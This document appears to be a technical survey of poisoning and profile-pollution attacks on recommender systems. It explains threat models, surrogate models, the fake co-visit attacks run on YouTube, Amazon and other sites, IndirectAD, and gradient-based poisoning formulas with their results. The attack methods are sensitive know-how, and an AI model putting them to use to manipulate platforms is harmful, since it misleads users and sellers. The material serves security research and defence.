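# Black-box and white-box attacks on recommender systems: surrogate models, queries and transfer

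## Recommender systems, attacks on them, and degrees of access

A recommender system is software that predicts which items a person is likely to want from a catalogue too large to browse, and shows them the few it ranks highest. The items may be films, products, news stories or job adverts. According to *Manipulating Recommender Systems* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), the recommenders at YouTube, Netflix, Amazon and Google Play are all based on collaborative filtering, which means they learn from what many users did, so one person's purchases affect what other people see. This makes the recommendations good, but it also gives some influence over them to anyone who can open an account or slip a few views into somebody else's. How much influence an attacker has depends partly on how much of the system's inner workings they can see.

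### From a table of clicks to a ranked list

A recommender system works from a table with one row per user and one column per item. Sometimes the cells hold explicit feedback, such as star ratings. More often the feedback is implicit, such as a purchase or a view, and a cell holds 1 if the user interacted with the item and 0 otherwise. A 0 does not mean dislike, and *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2026) treats it as unknown. The recommender computes a relevance score for every cell, including the empty ones. For each user, it then ranks the items that the user has not yet interacted with and returns the k highest-scoring ones, called the top-k list.

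Matrix factorization, the simple case, assigns every user and every item an embedding, which is a short list of learned numbers. The score is the inner product of the two embeddings, found by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. If a user's embedding is (2, 1), then an item at (1, 0) scores 2, an item at (0, 1) scores 1 and an item at (1, 1) scores 3, so the user's top-2 list is the third item followed by the first. Training starts from arbitrary values and adjusts them until the scores come close to what the table records or, in a common variant called Bayesian Personalized Ranking (BPR), until the items a user has chosen score above the ones she hasn't. The embeddings are the model's parameters and here make up practically the whole model, so someone who has them can reproduce every list.

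Graph-based models start from the same table but treat it as a network, with a link wherever a user interacted with an item. The usual example is *LightGCN* (He, Li and colleagues, 2020). Every user and item gets a starting embedding. In each round, the model computes a new embedding for each from a weighted sum of its neighbours' embeddings, where a link counts for less if the user or item at either end has many links. After one round a user's embedding reflects the items she chose, and after two it reflects other users who chose those items. LightGCN averages the embeddings from all the rounds and scores by inner product, as before. Only the starting embeddings need training. The model is "light" because it leaves out parts of an older graph model, NGCF. Removing two standard neural-network operations from NGCF raised its recall (a measure of accuracy, defined below) by 9.57%, and LightGCN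 beat NGCF by about 16% on average. *LightGCN: Evaluated and Enhanced* (Kapralova, Pantea and Blahovici, 2023) reproduced the original findings. Attack papers still regularly use LightGCN as a victim model, as Xie and colleagues (2026) do alongside BPR. The network structure appeals to attackers because a fake user is a new node whose links affect the embeddings of the items it interacts with.

Unlike the models above, sequential recommenders take a user's history as an ordered sequence and predict the next item. Three of them recur in the attack literature. *Neural Attentive Session-based Recommendation* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2017) introduced NARM, which runs a recurrent network over the clicks and updates a running summary at each one. It then combines the final summary with a weighted sum of the earlier ones, so a stray click on trousers during a search for shirts can get little weight.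 *Self-Attentive Sequential Recommendation* (Kang and McAuley, 2018) introduced SASRec, which replaces the running summary with self-attention. At each position, the model computes a weight for every item so far and uses these weights to combine the items' embeddings. *BERT4Rec* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2019) uses similar layers but lets each position draw on items both before and after it. Ordinary next-item training would then reveal the answer to the model, so it is trained to fill in items blanked out at random from the history. To make a recommendation, the model fills in a blank added to the end of the history.

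SASRec stores no user embeddings. It computes a user's vector afresh from her recent history (at most 200 items in the MovieLens experiments and 50 in the others) and scores items by their inner product with that vector. This matters for attacks because changing the history immediately changes the recommendations.

The evidence that BERT4Rec beats SASRec is mixed. Sun and colleagues found that it did on all four of their datasets. But *A Systematic Review and Replicability Study of BERT4Rec for Sequential Recommendation* (2022) found that published comparisons of the two disagree, that the available implementations fail to reproduce the original results with their default settings, and that BERT4Rec ranks first only after long enough training. So attacks on "BERT4Rec" in two different papers may have targeted models of quite different quality.

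More recent systems use large language models, either to produce the recommendations or to supply an ordinary recommender with information from the items' text. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models*, name ByteDance's HLLM, Kuaishou's OneRec and Amazon's Rufus among those in industrial use. Older models, which identify items only by ID number, are still commonly used in experiments. For example, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Cognitive Distribution and Behavior-Consistent Framework for Black-Box Attacks on Recommender Systems*, run all their experiments on NARM, SASRec and BERT4Rec.

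### What the attacker changes, and to what end

Data poisoning adds fake user profiles to the training data. It has no effect until the platform retrains its model, but it can then affect every real user. Profile pollution adds items to one real user's history. It changes only that user's recommendations and needs no retraining.

Yue, He and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Attacks on Sequential Recommenders via Data-Free Model Extraction*, write both pollution and poisoning as search problems. In pollution, the attacker looks for items z to append to a history x so that the recommender's output for the combined sequence exposes the target item (the one the attacker wants recommended more often) as much as possible. In poisoning, the attacker looks for a set of fake profiles that, once the recommender is retrained on both real and fake profiles, maximizes the target's exposure across all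 users. The poisoning search includes a full training run, because the effect of the fake profiles can be measured only after retraining. In their experiments, pollution meant appending 10 items to MovieLens histories, which average 166 items, and 2 items to the much shorter histories in the other datasets. Poisoning meant adding one fake user for every hundred real ones.

Unlike poisoning, profile pollution requires access to a user's account or browser, which Nguyen and colleagues think limits its scale. They consider poisoning the more serious threat, both to commerce and to public opinion. Yue and colleagues assume the attacker has the access that pollution needs and leave the question of how to get it to security research. Many papers call poisoning a "shilling" or "profile injection" attack, and Xie and colleagues call it an "injective attack". All these terms refer to putting fake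 users in the training data, not to profile pollution.

Attacks may aim at promotion, which moves a target item up users' lists, demotion, which moves it down, or general degradation, which makes the recommendations worse for everybody. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Recommendation*, use the older words "push" and "nuke" for promotion and demotion. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems*, expect promotion and demotion mostly from individual sellers, and degradation from a rival platform. Cheng and colleagues add that degradation requires more of the attacker and is rarer in practice, though it makes a useful stress test. Xie and colleagues also distinguish attacks on all users from attacks on a group, such as female users.

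Most papers formulate the attack for promoting an item and note that demoting one is the same problem with "maximize" changed to "minimize". This is mathematically correct, but the measured effects are less symmetrical because an item shown to hardly anyone has almost no exposure to lose.

### Degrees of access

The victim model is the recommender under attack. An attack is white-box when the attacker has the victim's parameters, architecture and training data. It is gray-box when the attacker has part of that knowledge, most often the training data but not the model. It is black-box when the attacker has neither the parameters nor the architecture, though papers differ on whether the attacker may still use training data or queries. A query is one input history submitted to the victim, which returns a ranked list. Platforms rarely disclose their algorithms, so gray-box and black-box attacks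 are the realistic ones for an outsider. *GuardAgent* (2026) proposes a defence for recommenders built on language models and, for this reason, tests it against a black-box attacker.

Access to a recommender's parameters matters because it lets an attacker compute gradients. A gradient gives, for each number that goes into a calculation, the rate at which the result changes as that number rises. Suppose a recommender represents a user by the average of the embeddings of the items in her history. Kang and McAuley point out that SASRec reduces to this when its attention weights are made equal and a few components are removed. Suppose also that the user has nine items in her history, the target item's embedding is (1, 2), and the attacker will append a tenth item. The target's score is the inner product of the new average with (1, 2), so the gradient of that score with respect to the tenth item's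 embedding is (0.1, 0.2). A candidate at (3, 0) contributes 0.3 to the target's score, while a candidate at (0, 2) contributes 0.4 and is the better choice, although its embedding has a smaller magnitude. An attacker who has the embeddings can do this calculation for the entire catalogue without submitting anything to the live system. Gradient-based optimization is more elaborate than this, partly because the appended item also raises the scores of the target's competitors, but it offers the same kind of advantage.

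An attacker without access to the model's parameters has to work by trial and error. The smallest of the usual datasets has 3,416 items, so there are 3,416 possible single additions to one user's history and more than eleven million ordered pairs. For poisoning, according to Xie and colleagues, the number of possibilities grows as the catalogue size raised to the product of the profile size and the number of fake users, which is too many to try. The attacker also gets little feedback. If the victim model returns only its top 100 items and an addition lifts the target item from rank 900 to rank 400, the attacker can't tell that it moved.

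Attackers who cannot get the victim's gradients usually train a surrogate model, a recommender they can inspect, and use its gradients to design the attack. The attack may not work on the victim, and the effect that an attack designed on a different model has on the victim is called transfer.

### Measuring lists

Agreement, or Agr@k, is the share of the victim's top k items that also appear in the surrogate's top k. If the victim returns A, B, C for one user and the surrogate returns B, A, D, both lists contain A and B, so Agr@3 is 2/3. An item's position matters only in determining whether it is in the top k, so for the same lists Agr@1 is 0 and Agr@2 is 1.

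The hit ratio, HR@k, is the share of users whose top k contains the item in question. When HR@k is used to measure accuracy, that item is the user's actual next choice, which the experimenter held out of training. If the item is B, both models score a hit for this user at k = 3, but only the surrogate does at k = 1. Recall@k is the share of a user's held-out items that appear in the top k. With a single held-out item, the normal set-up here, recall and hit ratio are the same number, and papers use the two names interchangeably.

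NDCG@k (normalized discounted cumulative gain) also depends on position. An item at position j contributes 1/log2(j + 1), which is 1 for first place, 0.63 for second and 0.5 for third. With one held-out item, NDCG is that value, or 0 if the item is missing from the top k. The victim ranks B second, so its NDCG is 0.63, while the surrogate ranks B first and has an NDCG of 1.

For this user, the surrogate is a more accurate recommender than the victim but still an imperfect copy of it. Accuracy is how well a list matches what the user did, and agreement is how well it matches what the victim returned. An attacker who wants a stand-in for the victim needs agreement, which a paper has not shown if it reports only the surrogate's recall.

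Attack papers apply HR and NDCG to the target item instead of the held-out one. If the target is D, the victim's list A, B, C counts as a miss. If an attack changes the list to A, D, B, it is a hit with an NDCG@3 of 0.63. If D appears in the top three for one user in four, HR@3 is 0.25.

These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how many items competed for the k places. To save computation, Kang and McAuley rank each held-out item against only 100 others, and Sun and colleagues do the same. Random guessing then gets an HR@10 of about 10%, compared with 0.3% on the full MovieLens catalogue. The choice of those 100 items also affects the score. Kang and McAuley draw them at random and report an HR@10 of 0.82 for SASRec on MovieLens-1M. Sun and colleagues draw them by popularity, which makes them harder to outrank, and report 0.66 for the same model on the same data. On the Steam dataset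 the gap is wider, 0.87 against 0.38. Other differences between the two set-ups may contribute, but the sampling probably explains most of the gap. A trivial recommender that ranks items by popularity drops from 0.43 to 0.14 on MovieLens-1M between the two papers, and Sun and colleagues attribute its low scores to how they drew the competing items.

### The datasets that recur

Researchers often use three public datasets. MovieLens-1M holds about a million film ratings. Kang and McAuley collected the Steam data, which are reviews from a large online video game shop. Amazon Beauty contains reviews from one category of products on Amazon. Researchers usually discard the rating values and treat each rating or review as an interaction. They then order each user's interactions by time and hold out the last item for testing and the one before it for validation. Yue and colleagues report the sizes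 below after this processing. Sparsity is the share of user-item pairs with no recorded interaction.

| Dataset | Users | Items | Average history | Longest history | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | 6,040 | 3,416 | 166 | 2,277 | 95.16% |
| Steam | 334,542 | 13,046 | 13 | 2,045 | 99.90% |
| Amazon Beauty | 40,226 | 54,542 | 9 | 293 | 99.98% |

The share of filled cells, given in the last column, is more than two hundred times higher in MovieLens-1M (about one in 20) than in Beauty (roughly one in 6,000). By Kang and McAuley's count, the average MovieLens film has 289 interactions and the average Beauty product has seven. A model has very little data on a typical Beauty product, and a few dozen fake interactions would outnumber the real ones. A result on MovieLens-1M alone is therefore weak evidence about a shop with a large catalogue and occasional customers.

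Datasets with the same name can also contain different data. Kang and McAuley's version of Beauty has 52,024 users, while Sun and colleagues' has 40,226. For Steam, Kang and McAuley count 334,730 users and Sun and colleagues count 281,428. The original Steam collection covered more than 2.5 million users, but Kang and McAuley removed close to nine in ten of them by dropping every user and every game with fewer than five interactions.

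## Deciding what the attacker knows and can do

The first step in testing a recommender is to write down what the attacker has access to. The term "black-box" isn't specific enough. Two attackers may both lack the victim model's parameters, but one has a copy of every purchase the model was trained on, while the other has no data but can request thousands of recommendation lists. An attack that works for the first may be useless to the second.

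### The access list

Published threat models differ mainly on eight points.

| Entry | What to write down |
|---|---|
| Parameters | Whether the attacker has the trained numbers, above all the item embeddings |
| Architecture | The exact model, only its general type, or nothing |
| Training interactions | All of them, a part, an old copy, data from a related service, or none; also whether user attributes such as gender come with them |
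| Item catalogue | Whether the attacker can list every item and see how popular each one is |
| Queries | How many, and what counts as one |
| Form of the answers | Scores or only a ranking, and how long the list is |
| Power to change data | How many fake users, how many items each, or how many items added to a real user's history |
| Retraining | When the victim learns from new data, and whether the attacker can tell |

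A threat model should list parameters and architecture separately, because an attacker who knows only the architecture can still train a surrogate of the same kind. Keeping the parameters secret also protects some models more than others. Fang, Gong and colleagues (2018), in *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems*, attack a recommender that ranks items by a random walk over the network of users and items. The recommender lists the unrated items that the walk visits most often. Its only parameter is the fixed probability that the walk jumps back to its starting user at each step (0.3 by default). An attacker with the ratings and this number can reproduce every list, whereas a working copy of SASRec needs an embedding for every item in the catalogue.

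A query budget is only meaningful if the tester defines what counts as one query. Yue and colleagues count each input history as one unit, but they record the victim's list after each item is added to the history. A history of 50 items therefore counts as one unit but can yield about 50 lists. A platform that limits the number of lists it serves would count the same budget as many times larger.

A threat model should also state in absolute numbers how much data the attacker can change, because one per cent of users means about 60 accounts on MovieLens-1M and 10,000 on a service with a million users. It should also give the number of interactions in each fake profile, since ten accounts with 200 interactions each add far more to a sparse dataset than ten accounts with five each.

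### One label, several attackers

Fang and colleagues define all three levels of access by what the attacker knows about the model. Their white-box attacker knows the algorithm and its restart probability, the gray-box attacker knows only the algorithm, and the black-box attacker knows neither. All three attackers have the table of ratings.

Wang and Ge (2026), in *Fairness Attacks on Recommender Systems*, also call their attacker black-box and let it see full or partial training data. Xie and colleagues hide the model and give the attacker every real interaction. This is practically the same access, but they call it gray-box. Yue and colleagues use "black-box" for an attacker who has no interactions or popularity figures and has to learn from the victim's ranked lists. Their attacker usually knows the victim's model type, although they relax this assumption in some experiments.

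Other attackers use data from outside the target platform. In their survey *Poisoning Attacks against Recommender Systems*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024) describe CopyAttack, which copies real user profiles from one platform to another. CopyAttack trains a surrogate on the outside data, then adjusts it with part of the target platform's data. In *IndirectAD*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025) assume the attacker has part of the platform's data or data from a closely related domain, and they also call this black-box.

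| Threat model | Label | Victim's model | Interactions the attacker has | Answers from the victim | What the attacker can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Black-box | Unknown | Full rating table | Not used | Adds fake users |
| Wang and Ge | Black-box | Unknown | All or part | Not used | Adds fake users, each with a chosen gender |
| Xie and colleagues | Gray-box | Unknown | All | Not used | Adds fake users |
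| Mao and colleagues | Black-box | Unknown | Part, or related data | Not used | Adds fake users, at most 0.1% of the user base |
| CopyAttack, as Wang and colleagues describe it | Black-box | Unknown | Another platform's, plus part of the target's | Limited queries | Adds copies of real profiles |
| Yue and colleagues | Black-box | Type usually known, parameters unknown | None | Limited number of ranked lists | Adds fake users or extends a real history |

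Sorting these papers by label would separate Xie and colleagues from Wang and Ge, even though their attackers have nearly the same access. It would also group Fang's gray-box attacker with Xie's, although only Fang's knows the algorithm. Even when attackers have the same access, the results may not be comparable. Wang and Ge measure how much an attack widens the gap in recommendation quality between men and women, which can't be compared with a hit ratio for a promoted item.

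Comparing the hit ratios of Yue and colleagues with those of Xie and colleagues would be unfair to both, because Xie's attacker has data that Yue's never sees, while Yue's can query the victim and usually knows its type. Ranking a profile-pollution result against a poisoning result would also be unfair, because an attacker who can write in a person's own history has a power that no number of fake accounts provides. A fair comparison changes only the attack and keeps everything else the same, including what the attacker knows and can do, the dataset, the victim and the length of the recommendation list.

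The most generous assumption in the table is that the attacker has full access to the interactions. Xie and colleagues defend it by noting that attackers can scrape open interfaces and public user profiles, and Mao and colleagues cite the existing datasets for Amazon and Steam. The assumption is reasonable for ratings and reviews, which sites publish. It is much weaker for clicks and views, which many recommenders learn from and which Yue and colleagues think an outsider could hardly obtain. In the two studies of live services below, the attackers worked without the training data, relying on what a visitor can see and on published accounts of how the systems ranked items.

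### Writing in other people's histories

*Take This Personally* (Xing, Meng and colleagues, 2013) showed that outsiders could pollute people's profiles on YouTube, Google Search and Amazon. The attack exploited cross-site request forgery, a weakness that lets one web page make a visitor's browser send requests to another site, which then records them as the visitor's own actions. The attackers observed which items the service suggested after a given view or search, then planted the views or searches that led to their target. They used no gradients or surrogate model.

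On YouTube, the researchers promoted videos from 100 channels drawn at random from the 2,000 with the most subscribers. The attack worked every time with fresh accounts. YouTube listed 20 to 40 suggestions beside a video and chose only two of them from the user's history. Target videos took both of those places beside all 114 videos the researchers opened. The researchers also promoted a video of their own by recruiting volunteers to watch another of their uploads and then that video, and fewer than 70 views of each were enough.

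People with real histories were harder to influence. Of 22 volunteers, 14 (64%) reported a target video beside each of the three videos they chose to watch. Longer histories seemed to offer some protection, but only ten volunteers shared theirs, and there were clear exceptions, such as one person with almost 3,500 past views who saw a target nearly 80% of the time. The researchers tried only one moderately popular channel on these volunteers, so the success rate could be quite different for another channel.

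Google's search results were harder to move. The attack on personalization by recent searches moved 729 of 2,136 web pages up within the first page of results or onto it. The effect lasted for ten minutes or four further searches, whichever came first. The attack on the long-term profile raised 17% of the pages that started on the first page of results and brought fewer than 1% of the others onto it. But its effect lasted longer, and 72 of 100 sampled pages that it had promoted were still promoted after 60 more searches on other subjects.

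Amazon recommended about 78% of the 3,200 best-selling products that the researchers targeted. The rate was 5% for gift cards, where Amazon tended to recommend its own. It was also lower for obscure products, probably because few purchases linked them to other products.

Xing and colleagues described their attacks as fragile. A service could require each request to carry a token that the site had issued, or YouTube could disregard a report of a long viewing that arrived seconds after the video began. These results are therefore poor evidence that outsiders can still edit histories on the same services. They are better evidence of how the recommenders respond to false items. Once those items were in the history, the lists often changed, including for people with years of genuine activity. Yue and colleagues assume malware on the user's device instead of forged requests. A token wouldn't stop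 that, but infecting a device demands much more of the attacker, so the access list should include whichever of the two a test assumes.

### Fake co-visits on five services

An attacker who can't edit other users' histories can still visit pages. In *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems* (2017), Yang, Gong and Cai studied the lists that sites display under headings such as "People who viewed this also viewed". Everyone who opens an item sees its list, so one successful attack reaches all of that item's visitors.

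These lists come from counting. Two items are similar if many users visited both, with a discount for popularity. According to Google's published description of the YouTube system of the time, the similarity of items i and j was

s(i, j) = w(i, j) / (w(i) × w(j)),

where w(i, j) is the number of co-visits and w(i) the number of visits to i. Suppose the last item on a video's list has 1,000 visits, 20 of them shared with that video. Its ratio of shared visits to all visits is 0.02. A target with 1,000 visits and none shared needs m fake co-visits such that m / (1,000 + m) is greater than 0.02, which gives m = 21. (The popularity of the video itself affects both sides equally and drops out.) The system also excluded items whose total visits fell below a threshold.

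Yang and colleagues used this formula to show how much each piece of knowledge helps an attacker. An attacker with high knowledge knows all the counts and the threshold, and can compute m exactly. One with medium knowledge sees the lists and each item's popularity but not the co-visits, and must use an upper bound, which wastes visits. One with low knowledge sees only the lists and must also guess popularity from signs such as the number of reviews. In a simulation with 100,000 items, the low-knowledge attacker gained almost a third as much extra exposure as the high-knowledge attacker. This probably overstates how well a low-knowledge attacker would do, because the simulated reviews tracked popularity closely (a correlation of 0.8).

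They then ran the attack from one computer on YouTube, eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn, spending about a week estimating what they couldn't see and three weeks attacking. They chose 20 items to promote and 20 to demote on each service. They had medium knowledge of YouTube because it displayed view counts. On average, each promoted video there entered the recommendation lists of more than 200 other videos, which together had over 600,000 views. The attack succeeded on more than half of the videos whose lists they targeted. They targeted only videos with 500 to 10,000 views because more popular ones needed more co-visits than their equipment could supply.

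The other four services hid popularity, and results were weaker. On eBay, Yang and colleagues attacked fewer items and succeeded with a smaller share of them. A promoted restaurant on Yelp entered the lists of just over 20 others, and a promoted person on LinkedIn entered about 15 lists. Some entries on Yelp never moved, perhaps because they were paid for. The Amazon figures need more caution because they exclude items whose lists disappeared after the attack had succeeded. Amazon showed the list only for items with few recent purchases.

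Demotion was harder than promotion on YouTube, because pushing an item off a list means lifting several others above it.

Hiding popularity hurt the attacker in the simulation, where showing it only in bands of 2,000 visits cut the attack's effect by about 40%. The difference between YouTube and eBay fits this result, but it is one comparison between two very different sites, and eBay also appeared to give much more weight to registered users than to anonymous visitors.

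These results concern a recommender that counts co-visits and learns no embeddings. Yang and colleagues said it was unclear whether fake co-visits would affect the deep-learning system that Google researchers had by then described for YouTube's personal recommendations. *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems*, by Huang, Mu and colleagues, later studied poisoning of deep-learning recommenders. The 2017 results are still good evidence that ordinary visits can reach a live recommender's data and change what other users see, but they don't show how often such an attack would succeed against a neural model.

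### IndirectAD and very small numbers of fake users

Poisoning research often assumes that the attacker controls about 1% of all users, which critics consider unrealistic on a large platform. Mao and colleagues designed an attack, IndirectAD, meant to work with only 0.1% or 0.05%. It promotes a "trigger" item that the intended audience would readily accept, instead of promoting an unattractive target directly. The fake profiles include both items, so that the recommender learns to associate them.

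The attacker first trains a surrogate on part of the data using WRMF, a form of matrix factorization that gives observed interactions more weight than missing ones. For each candidate trigger item, the attacker takes one step of gradient-based promotion and measures how much the attack's loss falls, then chooses the item with the largest drop. Trying all 20,679 items in the Amazon Books data took about three hours and 24 minutes, while trying only the 500 most popular took eight minutes and kept 95.5% of the effect.

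The attacker then fills the fake profiles with random items, adds the trigger and the target, and improves the profiles by gradient descent on

L = α L(target) + (1 − α) L(trigger),

retraining the surrogate as the profiles change. Each term is lower when the users in question are more likely to see that item. The default α is 0.5, and values from 0.1 to 0.9 gave similar results.

Mao and colleagues tested the profiles on WRMF and on two autoencoders, networks that compress a record of interactions and reconstruct it. The WRMF victim had the same settings as the surrogate, so Mult-VAE, one of the autoencoders, is a better test of transfer to an unknown model. The table gives the percentage of intended users who had the target in their top 20 recommendations. The baseline is an earlier attack that promotes the target directly.

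| Dataset | Fake users | No attack | Baseline | IndirectAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Books | 10 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.76 |
| Amazon Books | 5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.48 |
| Amazon Arts | 9 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.78 |
| Amazon Arts | 4 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| Steam | 15 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.94 |
| Steam | 7 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| MovieLens-1M | 3 | 6.41 | 6.41 | 6.72 |
| MovieLens-1M | 1 | 7.04 | 6.72 | 7.25 |

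Having any effect with ten fake users is impressive, but the effects are small in absolute terms. Every Books figure in this experiment is a whole multiple of 0.0952%, or one user in 1,050, so the 0.76% is probably eight people. By the same reasoning, seven fake users on Steam won over one real user. The MovieLens results are inconclusive because the rate without any attack differs by 0.63 points between the two rows, more than IndirectAD added in either.

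The advantage over the baseline is also less stable than it appears in the table. The Books figures are for an audience with similar tastes. For randomly chosen users and a WRMF victim, Mao and colleagues report 0.40% for IndirectAD with ten fake users and zero for the baseline. In a later experiment with the same dataset, victim and type of audience, IndirectAD reached 0.74% and the baseline 0.31%. With five fake users, they reached 0.19% and 0.15%, a difference smaller than the variation between IndirectAD's runs.

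Earlier attacks can work even when fewer than 1% of users are fake. Fang and colleagues tried a crude attack on Amazon Instant Video data, with each fake user rating the target item and ten random items. About 25 fake users among 5,073 (0.5%) raised the share of users with the target in their top 10 from 0.2% to 1.8%. The same attack hardly worked on the much denser MovieLens-100K data, so sparsity probably matters as much as the percentage of fake users.

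Mao and colleagues also tested how easily fake profiles could be detected, scoring each profile by how often its pairs of items occur together in the data. They reported AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random fake profile as more suspicious than a random genuine one, where 0.5 is guesswork. With ten fake users, the AUC was 0.72 for IndirectAD and 0.60 for the baseline, because IndirectAD's fake profiles all share a pair. An existing detector, Catch the Black Sheep, never exceeded 0.22, which means it usually rated the fakes as less suspicious than real users. Mao and colleagues interpret this as a failure to flag the fakes, but a defender who noticed the pattern could reverse the ranking and get an AUC of at least 0.78.

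IndirectAD states that its attack was not tested against a platform's abuse defences, which it lists as the cost of accounts, checks on the timing of activity, bot detection and graph-based fraud detection. Using few accounts makes some of these easier to get past but doesn't remove them. The paper is best read as evidence of how little poisoned data it takes to manipulate a model once that data is in the training set.

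### What an offline test leaves out

In an offline poisoning test, the experimenter adds the fake users, retrains the victim and measures the result immediately. On the live services, Yang and colleagues saw a delay of 24 to 48 hours before lists changed, even for a system based on counts. A platform may retrain a neural model on a schedule that outsiders can't see. Real users also keep adding data, which may dilute the poison, and Wang and colleagues note in their survey that researchers have concentrated on immediate effects. A tester can better approximate live conditions by retraining several times, adding new genuine interactions each time, and reporting how quickly the effect fades.

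Live services also take more than one step to turn scores into the items a user sees. YouTube's older system collected candidates from the lists attached to each video a user had watched, then chose among them with some allowance for variety. In the experiments of Xie and colleagues and of Mao and colleagues, a single model ranks the items and its top k are the final recommendations. An item that reaches 20th place in such a test might be dropped in a second ranking. These tests can also underestimate an attack, since on a two-stage system it may need only to get the target among the candidates, after which a second model could favour it for other reasons.

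Offline tests of bot detection usually use only user profiles. Fang and colleagues trained a classifier on the ratings of labelled real and fake users, and it missed between 20% and 50% of the fakes. A platform's detector could miss fewer, because it can also use when an account was created, where it connects from and how fast it clicks, none of which appears in MovieLens. But it could also miss more, because it has to deal with attackers for whom it has no labelled examples.

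Catalogues change as well. eBay removed items from its lists when they sold out, so Yang and colleagues had to choose items with plenty of stock. By the time Xing and colleagues ran their YouTube test, 36 of the 150 videos they had planned to open were gone. An attacker who designs fake profiles from an old public dataset could easily fill them with items that no longer exist. Mao and colleagues simulate an attacker with outdated data by designing the attack on half of the data and training the victim on all of it. But they appear to have divided the data by user and not by date, so the attacker's catalogue is as current as the victim's.

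## The full-knowledge attack as a yardstick

When a black-box attack fails, either the attacker knew too little or the recommender was hard to move with so few fake users. A tester can separate these explanations by first running a white-box attack on the same victim, with the same target items and the same number of fake users. Suppose the target item appears in 1% of users' lists before any attack, in 21% after the white-box attack and in 11% after the black-box one. The black-box attack then kept half of the white-box gain:

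share kept = (limited − none) / (full − none) = (11 − 1) / (21 − 1) = 0.5.

If the white-box attack had reached only 2%, the failure of the black-box attack would be very weak evidence that secrecy protects the recommender.

In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering* (2016), Li, Wang and colleagues justify assuming full knowledge with Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. An attacker might learn the algorithm and its settings from an insider, for example, so a test that assumes secrecy could badly underestimate the danger.

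### Training inside the attack

Because the search for fake profiles includes a full training run, poisoning is a problem with two levels. Call the real data R, the fake profiles F and the model's parameters θ. The inner level is ordinary training on both kinds of data:

θ*(F) = the θ that minimizes T(R, θ) + T(F, θ),

where T is the training loss. The outer level changes the fake profiles to make an attack loss A as small as possible:

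choose F to minimize A(θ*(F)).

Tang, Wen and Wang (2020) set out the problem in this form in *Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems*, and researchers still use their formulation. Xie and colleagues start from it and add a third, worst-case level. *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (2025) extends the inner level to train a second model alongside the recommender. The outer level then balances promoting the target against keeping the fake profiles inconspicuous to that model.

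Tang and colleagues convert each user's scores into shares that add up to 1 and use −log p as the attack loss, where p is the target's share. This loss falls smoothly as the target's score rises, even when the target is far from the top of the list. The hit ratio can't serve as the loss because it stays the same until the target enters a user's top k, so it gives no gradient to follow.

A white-box attacker can rehearse the whole attack offline:

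1. Start with some fake profiles and train the recommender on the real and fake data together.
2. Compute the attack loss over the real users.
3. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to every entry in the fake profiles.
4. Change the entries slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then round them to permitted values.
5. Retrain and repeat.

The difficult step is the gradient. By the chain rule it has two parts:

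dA/dF = ∂A/∂F + (∂A/∂θ*) × (dθ*/dF).

In ordinary matrix factorization the first part is zero, since a real user's score is the inner product of two embeddings and no fake profile appears in that formula. Fake profiles affect the score only by changing the embeddings during training. The attacker therefore needs dθ*/dF, which is how much each trained parameter would shift if a fake profile changed slightly.

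### Getting a gradient through a training run

Li and colleagues found a way to estimate that shift without going back through training. Their main victim learns its embeddings by alternating minimization, which holds the item embeddings fixed while solving for the users, then does the reverse, and continues until neither changes. At that point every embedding satisfies a known equation. Differentiating the equation for an item's embedding v gives its response to a fake rating:

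change in v per unit of rating = (λI + S)⁻¹ u,

where u is the fake user's embedding, λ sets the strength of a penalty that keeps embeddings small, I is the identity matrix and S sums up the embeddings of everyone who rated the item (as a matrix of their products). An item with many raters has a large S, so one more rating barely moves it.

The formula is approximate because it assumes that real users' embeddings stay fixed, although retraining would also change them once the item embeddings changed.

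Li and colleagues tested the attack on a MovieLens dataset with 20 million ratings from 138,000 users. The attacker picked each fake user's films at random and optimized only the ratings, because optimizing the choice of films too is a much harder discrete problem. A second version imitated genuine users by keeping ratings close to each film's usual range and adding random noise during optimization. Both versions did better than fake profiles with random films and ratings, whether the aim was to distort predictions generally or to raise one film's predicted rating.

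Imitating real users made the attack slightly less effective at distorting predictions. However, a statistical test could distinguish the films rated by the plain version's fake users from those rated by real users (p < 0.05), but found no significant difference for the imitating version (p ≈ 0.7). That is encouraging for an attacker, though this was only one test and a platform could run others.

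Li's attack aims to change predicted ratings across the whole table, but a seller wants an item to reach the top ten. Fang, Gong and Liu (2020), in *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems*, designed an attack for top-ten lists. For each real user, it compares the target item with the items currently in that user's list, and adds a penalty close to 1 for each item clearly ahead of the target and close to 0 for each item clearly behind.

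Fang and colleagues also used influence functions to change which real users the attack loss counts. An influence function estimates how much a prediction would change if one rating were missing from the training data, without retraining the model. The estimate combines the gradient of the prediction, the gradient of that rating's training loss and the curvature of the total training loss. They score each rating by adding up the sizes of these estimated changes across all users' predictions for the target item, then add up the scores of each user's ratings. The attack loss counts only the 400 users with the highest totals.

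The attack builds fake users one at a time. For each, it solves for a full set of continuous ratings and keeps the 20 items with the largest values as filler items, the items a fake user rates besides the target. It then replaces those values with random ratings drawn around each item's average rating from genuine users, and gives the target the maximum rating.

The table shows the percentage of real users who have the target in their top ten when the attacker has full knowledge. Music is an Amazon dataset with 8,844 users, and Yelp has 11,534. Without an attack, the figures are 0.17% for Music and 0.15% for Yelp.

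| Dataset | Fake users | Li and colleagues' plain attack | Loss counts all users | Loss counts 400 random users | Loss counts 400 influential users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 0.3% | 1.1 | 5.0 | 1.4 | 5.4 |
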